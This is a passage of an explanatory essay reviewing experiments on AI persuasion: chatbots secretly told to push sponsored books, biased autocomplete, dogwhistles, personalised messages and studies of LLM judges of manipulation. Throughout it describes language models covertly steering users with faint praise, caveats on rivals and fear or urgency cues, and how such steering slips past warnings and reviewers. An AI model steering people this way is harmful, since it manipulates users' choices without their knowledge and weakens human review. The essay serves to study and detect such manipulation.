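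### What people did when they learned the truth

Before they learned about the sponsorship, participants could keep the book they had chosen or swap it for a dollar. In each condition, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 points in the search condition, which could easily be chance. It fell by 3.2 points in the plain chat condition and by about 5 in each of the three persuasion conditions.

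Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction, because people stood by their choices as often after persuasion as without it. That conclusion seems too generous. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet 62% of the people in the strong persuasion condition preferred a dollar to their book. Of the roughly 150 who had kept their book, 26 (about 17%) gave it up after the debriefing, compared with 8% in the search condition. Some of those 150 had chosen books that nobody promoted and had no reason to change their minds, so regret may have been more common among the people who were steered.

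However, the steered participants hadn't lost much. The sponsored book was as good a match as the others on average, and people in every condition were about equally confident that their book would suit them. The experiment is strong evidence that the assistant changed choices, but it provides almost no evidence of harm. The stakes were also much lower than in an operation, since most people would trade the free book for a dollar. With so much at stake, the hospital's patient might read a note more carefully, or might rely even more on the hospital's advice.

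### Faint praise for the other books

To find out how the assistants steered people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven strategies, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. They used three language models to check every description in 1,207 conversations for these strategies, and counted a strategy only if all three models detected it. The results agreed closely with those of two human coders on a sample of 75 descriptions.

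Under strong persuasion, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They were also 65 points more likely to tell the customer that a sponsored book suited the customer's particular tastes. They gave the other books caveats and warnings 55 points more often, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often.

Outright false claims were only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so checking descriptions against the catalogue would have caught very little. But the assistants often added plausible claims about a sponsored book's reception that could not be checked against the catalogue. A reviewer with time to look up book reviews might have caught some of those.

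The strategies most strongly associated with customers choosing a sponsored book were those aimed at its rivals. Salvi and colleagues estimate that customers would be about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book if the assistant put caveats on every rival and none on the sponsored book, rather than treating all the books alike. The estimated increase is 19 points for describing the rivals minimally and 12 points for telling customers that the sponsored book suited them.

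These are associations, because the assistants chose their own strategies during each conversation. A customer who already liked the sponsored book might have led the assistant to be less enthusiastic about the others. The assistants also used superlatives for sponsored books so consistently that we can't tell from the data how much they mattered. When the researchers added the length and tone of the descriptions to the analysis, no single measure remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It's plausible that criticizing the other books works better than praising the sponsored one, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

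The finding still matters to a reviewer because a comparison can be slanted even when each description in it is fair. One of the researchers' examples of a minimal description is "A collection of cosmic horror short stories." A reviewer who reads only that sentence will find it accurate and neutral. The comparison becomes slanted when the next book gets a paragraph on why this particular customer will love it.

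Reading all five descriptions together helps a reader detect steering but doesn't prove it, because an honest bookseller also says more about the book they would recommend and mentions the drawbacks of the others. Salvi and colleagues could recognise steering because sponsored books received warmer treatment across many conversations. Those books were chosen at random, so merit couldn't explain the pattern.

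Their experiment doesn't show how uneven an honest assistant's descriptions would be. They report that the plain chat treated sponsored and other books alike, and take this to mean that models without a persuasive goal describe products evenly. But the descriptions in the plain chat came from the catalogue, not the models. An auditor would want a condition in which the assistant writes its own descriptions and is only trying to help.

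An auditor who knew which books were sponsored wouldn't need many transcripts to detect steering. Suppose, in a hypothetical audit, that the auditor checks which of the five books has the longest description in each of 20 sets of recommendations. If sponsorship is assigned at random, an honest assistant would give the sponsored book the longest description about one time in five. If the sponsored book had it in 12 of the 20 sets, luck would be a poor explanation, because an honest assistant would produce that result in only about one in 10,000 such audits.

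The auditor, given access to the system, could also send the same request twice, attach the sponsorship marker to a different book the second time, and see whether the caveats then apply to different books. This is close to the test of intent that Ward and colleagues formalised, because it checks whether the assistant would have written the same words if they had served its objective less well.

The subtle assistants were harder, but not impossible, to catch this way. They nearly stopped giving rivals minimal descriptions (the gap fell from 42 points to 8) but kept most of the caveats (the gap fell only from 55 points to 38). Although the prompt told them to keep all the descriptions about the same length, sponsored books still got 29 more words on average, compared with 67 under strong persuasion.

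Hiding the persuasion also weakened it by 20.5 points. Once Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the differences in strategy, length and tone, less than 2 points of that gap remained. So the subtle assistants were less persuasive mostly because they were less uneven in ways the researchers could measure, although this estimate, too, rests on associations.

### Suggestions that finish people's sentences

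A writing assistant can influence someone without recommending anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to adopt the writer's position, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep GPT-3 on its assigned side.

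People who used the assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue for the view it favoured in their posts. Some were probably saving time, since the effect was largest for those who finished fastest, but it was still clear in people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. The effect also appeared in a survey afterwards. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small by the usual conventions.

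Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask people for their opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then feel committed to those opinions. Some of the same researchers repeated the work on a larger scale, in two experiments with 2,582 participants, and again found that people's stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026).

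In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Those who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The survey included unrelated questions to disguise the researchers' aim.

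In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, which addressed the main weakness of the 2023 study. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who received suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while those who wrote unaided didn't.

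In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Comparing them with all the unaided writers is risky, because they chose for themselves whether to accept its words. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused everything were more opposed to testing to begin with, which would make the shift harder to find.

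Another group in the first experiment read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing. The list had less influence than the live suggestions. A reviewer rating the arguments for accuracy or fairness would score them the same in either form, and could not tell from the text that the live suggestions change more minds.

Researchers don't yet know why writing with the assistant adds to the effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments also don't show whether the shift lasts, since they measured it only in the short term.

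### Warnings that came too early or too late

Most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't realise that the assistant was steering them. About three quarters of those who used it agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their argument. The survey item is not ideal, because someone who found the suggestions reasonable but not balanced might still have agreed.

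In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The team had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

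The warnings' failure makes more sense if people's opinions follow from what they have written. A warning tells them to distrust the assistant, but by the time they answer the survey, their own post contains some of the evidence for its side. The researchers wonder whether a warning would work better next to each biased suggestion. Salvi and colleagues put labels beside each promoted book, and those didn't help much either. But shopping for a novel differs from arguing about the death penalty, so the question is still open.

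Two smaller studies also tested what happens when people could know, or do know, about the steering. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one worked undisclosed advertisements into its answers, and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

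Half of the people who saw labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. Many users preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful, even though the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. Each group had so few participants that the exact proportions don't mean much. Even so, a company that compared these chatbots by user satisfaction might well have picked one with advertisements.

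In the earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to an assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The assistant had instructions to steer them subtly towards one product without lying. Reversing the steering would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants.

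Most participants (61%) noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them, despite what the paper's title suggests. The assistant still steered them, though somewhat less than it steered the other 39%, so noticing gave at best partial protection. But the people who noticed may have received the clumsiest sales talk, so we can't tell from this comparison how much noticing would have protected the same person.

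This 61% is much higher than the 22% in Salvi and colleagues' strong persuasion condition. Werner and colleagues asked whether the assistant was trying to influence the participant's choice, while Salvi and colleagues asked about bias in the recommendations. It's also easier to notice that the assistant keeps returning to one product when there are only two. Neither figure measures how detectable AI steering is in general, and a company or regulator could get a reassuring or an alarming number by changing the question.

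### What other readers made of the same text

In all of these experiments, the people being steered were shopping or writing, and nobody had asked them to look for steering. Two of the studies also had other readers examine the text, for separate reasons, and those readers found much more.

To confirm that their hidden instructions had worked, Jakesch and colleagues asked independent judges which side a sample of GPT-3's suggestions took. The judges labelled 86% of the complete sentences as supporting the intended side and only 8% as balanced. Where GPT-3 had finished a sentence that a participant began, 62% supported the intended side. Yet even when the assistant argued against participants' own opinions, only 30% of them said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it agreed with them, 10% did.

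Recipients can miss a slant that is obvious to someone asked to look for it. In an example Science News gives from the newer experiments, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The autocomplete experiments are good evidence that such text changes writers' opinions without their realising it. They are poor evidence that it would get past a review, because any competent reviewer would see that it isn't neutral.

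The subtle book descriptions would be a harder test. The three language models that coded them had advantages over an ordinary reviewer, including a detailed list of strategies, the catalogue entry for every book, and all five descriptions side by side. They were also told which book was sponsored, but instructed to ignore this. They could reliably find the caveats and the faint praise. Salvi and colleagues didn't ask them, or any reviewer without the list, to read a conversation and judge whether the assistant was steering the customer.

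## Messages that work on one audience and not another: experiments on targeting

The faint praise in the bookshop experiment was visible to anyone who knew to look for it. Politicians sometimes use dogwhistles, expressions that have a special effect on one audience but seem ordinary to everyone else. These are harder to check because what they convey depends on who hears them.

The term "dogwhistle" comes from opinion polling. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) recounts that Richard Morin of the Washington Post used it in 1988 to describe how small changes to a question sometimes changed the answers a great deal, because respondents heard something in the question that the researchers did not.

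### Codes that listeners recognise and codes they don't

Saul separates overt dogwhistles from covert ones. George W. Bush used an overt one in his 2003 State of the Union address, when he spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners would take this as filler, but many fundamentalist Christians know the phrase as a reference to the power of Christ. Whether they hear a religious claim in it or simply a sign that Bush was one of them, they are aware that they have recognised something.

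The target audience of a covert dogwhistle doesn't notice it either. Saul's main example is a 1988 television advertisement for George H. W. Bush, which criticised a prison furlough programme in the state governed by his opponent, Michael Dukakis. It told the story of Willie Horton, who attacked a couple while on furlough. The advertisement never mentioned race in words, but a photograph showed that Horton was Black. In data from the campaign, racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they were exposed to the advertisement. This link weakened after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. The data suggest that the advertisement did not make voters more resentful.

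On Saul's account, the advertisement caused an attitude people already had to influence a decision, and they would have rejected that influence if they had noticed it. Saul calls this a covert perlocutionary act. A perlocutionary act, in Austin's sense, produces an effect by speaking, and a covert one fails if the audience recognises that the speaker intends the effect. Most deception also fails if the audience recognises the intention.

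If that is right, telling people about a covert dogwhistle should remove most of its effect. But in the previous experiments with AI systems, warnings didn't stop the autocomplete from shifting opinions, and labels did little to stop people choosing sponsored books. Those systems evidently didn't depend on going unnoticed, so disclosure may be a good remedy only for steering that does.

Many things change during an election campaign, and Saul accepts that the movement in the polls proves little by itself. A survey experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley, which Saul also describes, is cleaner. They asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. For half the participants, the question said "violent inner city criminals" instead. Without the extra words, people's racial attitudes didn't predict their answers. With them, racial conservatives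 became more likely to favour prisons and racial liberals more likely to oppose them. (Saul notes that the liberals may have consciously spotted the euphemism.)

A reviewer who compared only the average answers to the two questions could have missed most of this, because the groups moved in opposite directions.

People can also pass on a dogwhistle without knowing it. The Horton advertisement got most of its reach from reporters who replayed it in stories about negative campaigning. In another experiment that Saul discusses, Valentino and colleagues found that a script about wasteful government spending strengthened the link between racial resentment and candidate preference even when the pictures showed only things like medical files and the Statue of Liberty. A language model trained on political writing could pick up such phrases in the same way, and they would affect readers even if nobody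 intended it.

### Testing a line from a hymn

A political scientist tested the coded phrase "wonder-working power" on two audiences. Participants watched an invented candidate for Congress, Mike Reynolds, give a short speech about compassion. Only the last sentence varied, containing either the phrase, an openly religious statement, or nothing religious.

The first audience was 402 Pentecostals, who were likely to know the phrase from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood". The researcher telephoned ten Pentecostal churches to check, and all five that agreed to answer questions knew the hymn. The second audience was a religiously mixed national sample of 783 people. The main results cover the Pentecostals who recognised the phrase and the people in the national sample who didn't. Both groups answered on five-point scales.

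| Audience and measure | Coded phrase | Openly religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals: first impression | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Pentecostals: likelihood of voting for Reynolds | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| National sample: first impression | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
| National sample: likelihood of voting for Reynolds | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

The coded phrase appealed to Pentecostals at least as much as open religious language did, and it lost Reynolds much less support among everyone else. It may still have hurt Reynolds somewhat. In the national sample, people who heard it were 0.14 points less likely to vote for Reynolds than people who heard nothing religious, a little under half the drop for open religious language. The effect on Pentecostals' votes was also weaker than the effect on their impressions, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the experiment should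 worry reviewers of AI messages, because the same sentence was a religious appeal to one group and close to neutral for another, and a reviewer from the second group would have had no reason to object to it.

*White by Another Name?*, a newer paper in Psychological Science, describes four preregistered experiments with 4,307 participants that found a less obvious signal. Reading about bias against Christians led White Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against White people. White Christians also thought a politician concerned about anti-Christian bias would be more willing to fight for White people. Both groups share a religion, so a Black Christian reviewer could understand every word and reference in the text and still not draw the inference.

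### Language models as reviewers of coded language

Language models have read text from far more groups than any human reviewer, but the best-known early test suggests that they can know a group's codes and still fail to explain them unless the prompt hints at a hidden meaning. For *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles and asked GPT-3 what they meant. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined "dogwhistle" nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt included a definition and the word "secretly".

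GPT-3 gave the covert meaning of 80.3% of the dogwhistles at least once across all the prompts Mendelsohn and colleagues tried. It had therefore learned something about most of them, but usually didn't produce it unless the prompt pointed toward a covert meaning. The researchers also took hateful messages and substituted dogwhistles for the names of the groups being attacked. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, consistently rated the altered messages as far less toxic.

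GPT-3 did worse on internet slang than on phrases from mainstream politics. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using posts from Incels, a misogynistic forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. They had Llama 3.3 define terms that experts had confirmed as in-group language, then had experts grade the definitions. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model was given no posts or background about the forum, and 90.3% were correct when it was given full instructions and ten posts that used the term.

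That is a large improvement from a small amount of information about the audience. But examples helped less when the models had to decide whether a word was coded. With examples, the models caught more of the coded words but also wrongly flagged more ordinary words.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found the same trade-off between catching coded messages and avoiding false alarms. It gave models a definition and some examples, then tested whether they could tell which online reviews contained coded Chinese slang, such as a phrase that literally reads "newspaper eat" but means that something isn't tasty. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B raised the fewest false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance.

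Many codes are ordinary words that people mostly use innocently, so a list of banned terms doesn't solve the problem. In some French online communities, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini read a comment containing the word literally, as a remark about the cost of teachers and Swedes, and points out that a human reviewer who didn't know the code would probably do the same. Lists also go out of date, and *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) found that the best existing systems were not useful for finding new dogwhistles in large collections of social media posts.

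None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably recognize many more codes. That should help reviewers with any code a group uses in public, but not with associations that belong to one person. If an AI assistant remembers that a patient's father died after months on tablets, a passing reference to "a long course of treatment" could frighten that patient and mean nothing to anyone else, and a reviewer could not find the reason in any public text.

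### How much does an AI gain by knowing its recipient?

An AI system that can write a different message for every reader might not need codes. Jones and Bergen list several reasons to expect language models to be good at tailoring messages. The models can adapt to a person's writing style as well as to stated facts about them, ask questions to find out more, and hold back an argument until they know enough to present it well. But Jones and Bergen also note that some studies of targeted messages found only a limited advantage, and the results of experiments with AI also conflict.

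In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit particular personality traits, ideologies or moral outlooks. The messages had more influence on people whose profile they matched.

Hackenburg and Margetts found no such advantage the same year, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants entered facts about themselves, and GPT-4 immediately wrote each of them a message on one of four political issues. Other participants got a message that GPT-4 wrote without those facts.

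*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which shares two researchers with the bookshop experiment, seemed to reverse the result. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West had participants debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents the participant's age, gender, education, political affiliation and similar details.

Later in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science*. They had 19 language models talk to people about 707 political issues, and compared personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive.

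| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788, across seven small studies | Messages that did or didn't match the reader's profile | Matched messages had significantly more influence |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One tailored message or one general message | Support rose 4.83 points with tailoring and 6.20 without (difference not significant) |
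| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | GPT-4 with personal data or a human without it | 81% higher odds of greater agreement after debating GPT-4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977, across three experiments | Conversations with or without personalisation | Personalisation added less than one point |

The 81% in the table compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human opponent without any, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without the data also did somewhat better than the human opponents, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore suggests that the data helped, but the estimate is very uncertain. Even the 81% has a plausible range of 26% to 161%.

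The two experiments led by Hackenburg are much larger, and their results agree quite well. In the 2024 experiment, tailored messages did slightly worse than general ones. The reported p-value of 0.226 implies a plausible range from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, which is consistent with the small gain found in 2025.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people to rate messages, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured how far a message moved people's views on an issue. Someone can find an advertisement appealing because it sounds like them without changing their mind about anything. The results also depend on what the targeted message is compared with. A message for extraverts should look good to an extravert when the alternative suits a different kind of person, but it has to be more effective to beat a good message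 written for everybody.

The AI may also receive the wrong facts. Knowing that a patient is terrified of anaesthetics helps a writer predict how she will weigh an operation against tablets far more than knowing that she is a 58-year-old woman with a degree. A finding that demographic details add little therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from a single relevant fact.

The difference can't be due only to dialogue, which lets a model respond to objections, because the debates and the 2025 experiment in Science both used dialogue and had different results. But dialogue does make the effect of personal data harder to measure. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can infer people's politics from discussions of general topics, and that they do more than count words that one party uses more often. Researchers who posted AI-written comments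 on Reddit similarly had a model infer traits of the people they were answering. So a model that starts a conversation with no profile of the other person may have a fairly good one by the end. An experiment that adds a profile at the start measures the value of that extra information, so a small result doesn't show that fitting the reply to the person is useless.

The 2025 experiment in Science found that other methods increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Training models specifically for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. The successful methods mostly worked by getting the models to make more factual claims in the conversation, but they also made those claims less accurate.

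This is fairly good news for reviewers, because they can check a factual claim without knowing who received it. Checking doesn't help much with the patient notes, where every figure is correct. A persuasive conversation may also contain dozens of claims, and checking them all takes far longer than reading them.

### Small averages and susceptible readers

An average over everyone can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the hospital's system tailors its notes to patients' fears, and this raises the chance of choosing surgery by 10 percentage points for 5% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average increase would be half a percentage point, which is comfortably consistent with the results of both large political experiments.

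A trial that included every kind of patient would need about 157,000 people for each version of the note to detect that half point reliably (assuming, as before, that about half choose surgery). A trial restricted to the susceptible 5% would need only about 400 for each version, but identifying those patients is difficult. The chatbot that singled out 2% of its users learned to do so because it was rewarded through their ratings, but a researcher usually has no such feedback.

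Targeting can also work when no wording is better on average. Suppose the survival-first note makes half of the hospital's patients 10 points more likely to choose surgery than the other note does, and the other half 10 points less likely. The numbers are invented, but "inner city" produced the same pattern. Sending either note to everyone would lead to the same number of operations, so a trial would find no overall difference between them. A system that sends each patient the more effective note would raise the share choosing surgery by 5 points compared with sending everyone the same note.

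None of this is evidence that such susceptible groups exist for AI-written messages. The large experiments are good evidence that personal data does not make a language model dramatically better at changing most people's political views. They provide weaker evidence about medical decisions, and very little about the few people who are most susceptible.

### What the reviewer would need to know

If targeting adds little, a reviewer can learn something from their own reaction to a message. Even the physicians in the lung cancer experiment leaned towards surgery when the figures were about survival, so their reactions would have been a reasonable guide to the patients'. The hospital could give each of its two notes to a different group of reviewers and ask which treatment they would choose, instead of asking whether the note seems neutral. The groups need to be separate because a reviewer who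 saw both notes would probably work out what the test is about.

This works only for effects that reviewers and patients share. A Pentecostal reviewer would have caught the line from the hymn, so it helps to choose reviewers from the groups that receive the messages. For effects that depend on a particular patient's history, the reviewer needs to see whatever the system knew about that patient. The Incels results suggest even a little context can make a large difference when the reviewer is a model.

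An auditor could also repeat a request with one fact about the patient changed. If the survival figure comes first whenever the patient is anxious, the auditor has found a pattern that neither note would reveal alone. It might be harmless, since a good doctor also speaks differently to an anxious patient. The auditor would have to check whether the changes help anxious patients understand both treatments or consistently push them towards surgery.

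The auditor also has to guess which fact to change. Anxiety is an obvious choice, but a system with years of conversations to draw on could respond to thousands of facts. Showing reviewers all of them would give more people access to the private information that makes targeting possible, and a hospital would have good reasons to refuse.

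## Whether ratings track effects: studies of reviewers

A hospital that won't show its reviewers all the information the system has about each patient could give them the simpler job of looking for signs of manipulation in the notes, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Developers already do something similar when they count manipulative behaviour in a model's answers. This would protect patients only if the notes with more of these signs also change more decisions.

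### Counting cues and counting changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured both ratings and effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. Policy topics included whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements.

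About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. For half of this group, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, it had a covert goal but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

An LLM judge then checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal.

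The table shows how many people moved towards the side that the cards or the model favoured. People who started on that side, or exactly neutral, count as strengthened if they moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side count as reversed if they crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
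|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the version of the model told to manipulate people used cues more than three times as often as the other version but changed hardly any more minds. None of the differences between the two versions was statistically significant, including those in how many people agreed to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus.

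This result is imprecise, since for reversed views the data are consistent with the manipulative version doing anywhere from about 3 points worse to nearly 10 points better. The judge counted cues per reply, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues appeared independently in each reply, more than a third of the people who talked to the model given only a goal would have seen at least one, compared with over four fifths of those who talked to the model told to manipulate. The experiment therefore compares frequent manipulation with occasional manipulation rather than with none.

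In finance, telling the model to manipulate significantly increased the share of people whose views it strengthened. In health, it significantly increased both kinds of change in people's views. The instruction had no significant effect in any subject on what people did afterwards, such as investing their bonus or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. The study can't establish whether manipulative cues explain the health result, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, the only ones on which they had checked the judge's accuracy.

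Health was also odd because the model given only a goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very helpful, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its safety training on medical topics. The health cards also looked like focus group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

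Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy because it counts everyone who moved towards the favoured side, whether a manipulative cue or a good argument moved them. For example, it includes people who shifted money to the safe fund because of the model's accurate warning that the risky one could lose a quarter of its value. If most of the persuasion was honest, a count of manipulative cues would probably not track this measure closely.

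The researchers also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to end with less change in belief and behaviour. Those in which the model maligned a group, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, tended to end with more change in belief. These correlations are weak evidence that fear backfires, because the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

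The cue counts are uncertain too. The LLM judge matched academic experts' labels on 95% of clear-cut examples, but it matched ordinary people's labels on only 57% of a harder set. Experts also labelled a small number of the hard examples. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with the ordinary people was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the judge agreed with the experts more than the ordinary people did, but agreement on these examples was low among all three.

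Finally, the count depends on whether the participants are real. When the researchers used simulated participants, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 22.3% from the model given only a goal, more than double the rates with real people. An audit that uses simulated users, like Microsoft's audit for deception, may therefore misjudge how a model treats real ones. The simulations also included a model told only to help the participant decide, a comparison the human experiments lacked. The judge found cues in 1.9% of that model's replies, so a covert goal seems to increase manipulation considerably even when the instructions forbid deception.

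### Rating conversations whose effects are known

Jones and Bergen cite evidence that people's ratings of how effective an argument is are only weakly related to its actual effectiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar point. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated methods agree well with people when scoring arguments, but that the evidence is mixed for automated measures of changes in belief or behaviour.

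A more direct test is to have a reviewer rate whole conversations for manipulation, and compare the ratings with how the conversations affected the people in them. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, with GPT-4o as the reviewer. Each of 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as encouraging risky investments, or meant to benefit the user.

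The researchers then had GPT-4o rate every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. This produced nine scores, including ones for truthfulness, fairness and the presence of manipulative strategies. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). The ninth, a rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

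This study is the most direct evidence here on whether ratings track effects, and its ratings didn't. They may still have done what they were designed to do, since a reviewer can correctly flag a conversation full of manipulative tactics even if the tactics don't work. The study also measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so a participant whom the chatbot annoyed into the opposite view counts as strongly affected. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a trained human reviewer or a much stronger model might have done better.

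Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each participant's final belief from the conversation, the statement and the participant's starting belief. The predicted changes in belief correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, far more strongly than any of the manipulation scores did. Adding the participant's personality scores and demographic details made little difference.

Still, a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The average change was about 16 points, so predicting no change for every participant would have been off by that much on average. GPT-4o was off by 14, and Llama-3.1-70B by nearly 17. Knowing where people started probably helped the models, since a person who begins at 95 can hardly move up, so we don't know how much of their modest success came from understanding the conversation.

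Taking the position of a reviewer may make a model underestimate effects. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online discussions in which the person who started them confirms whether a reply changed their view. Models played that person or judged the exchange as an outside observer, and every model was harder to persuade as an observer. A hospital that asks a model whether a note would sway a patient might therefore get a more reassuring answer than if it asked the model to play the patient, though neither answer is a substitute for asking patients.

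Reviewers also find some features of a text much easier to rate than others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), human and model ratings correlated at 0.91 on calls to action and 0.88 on the use of named sources and figures, but only 0.29 on collaborative framing, which is whether the chatbot presents the discussion as a joint effort. The researchers think both raters interpreted the question reasonably. Neither of the easily rated features would distinguish the two patient notes, which contain the same kind of figures and no call to action.

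### Judges that know what to look for

So far the question has been whether ratings predict effects. A reviewer might settle for recognising manipulative text, whatever its effect. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well language models can do this. They defined ten categories of what they call hidden intentions, which are covert agendas that can influence a user:

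- strategic vagueness
- false authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- insecure code
- covert advertising
- political slant
- reinforcing the user's existing views
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation

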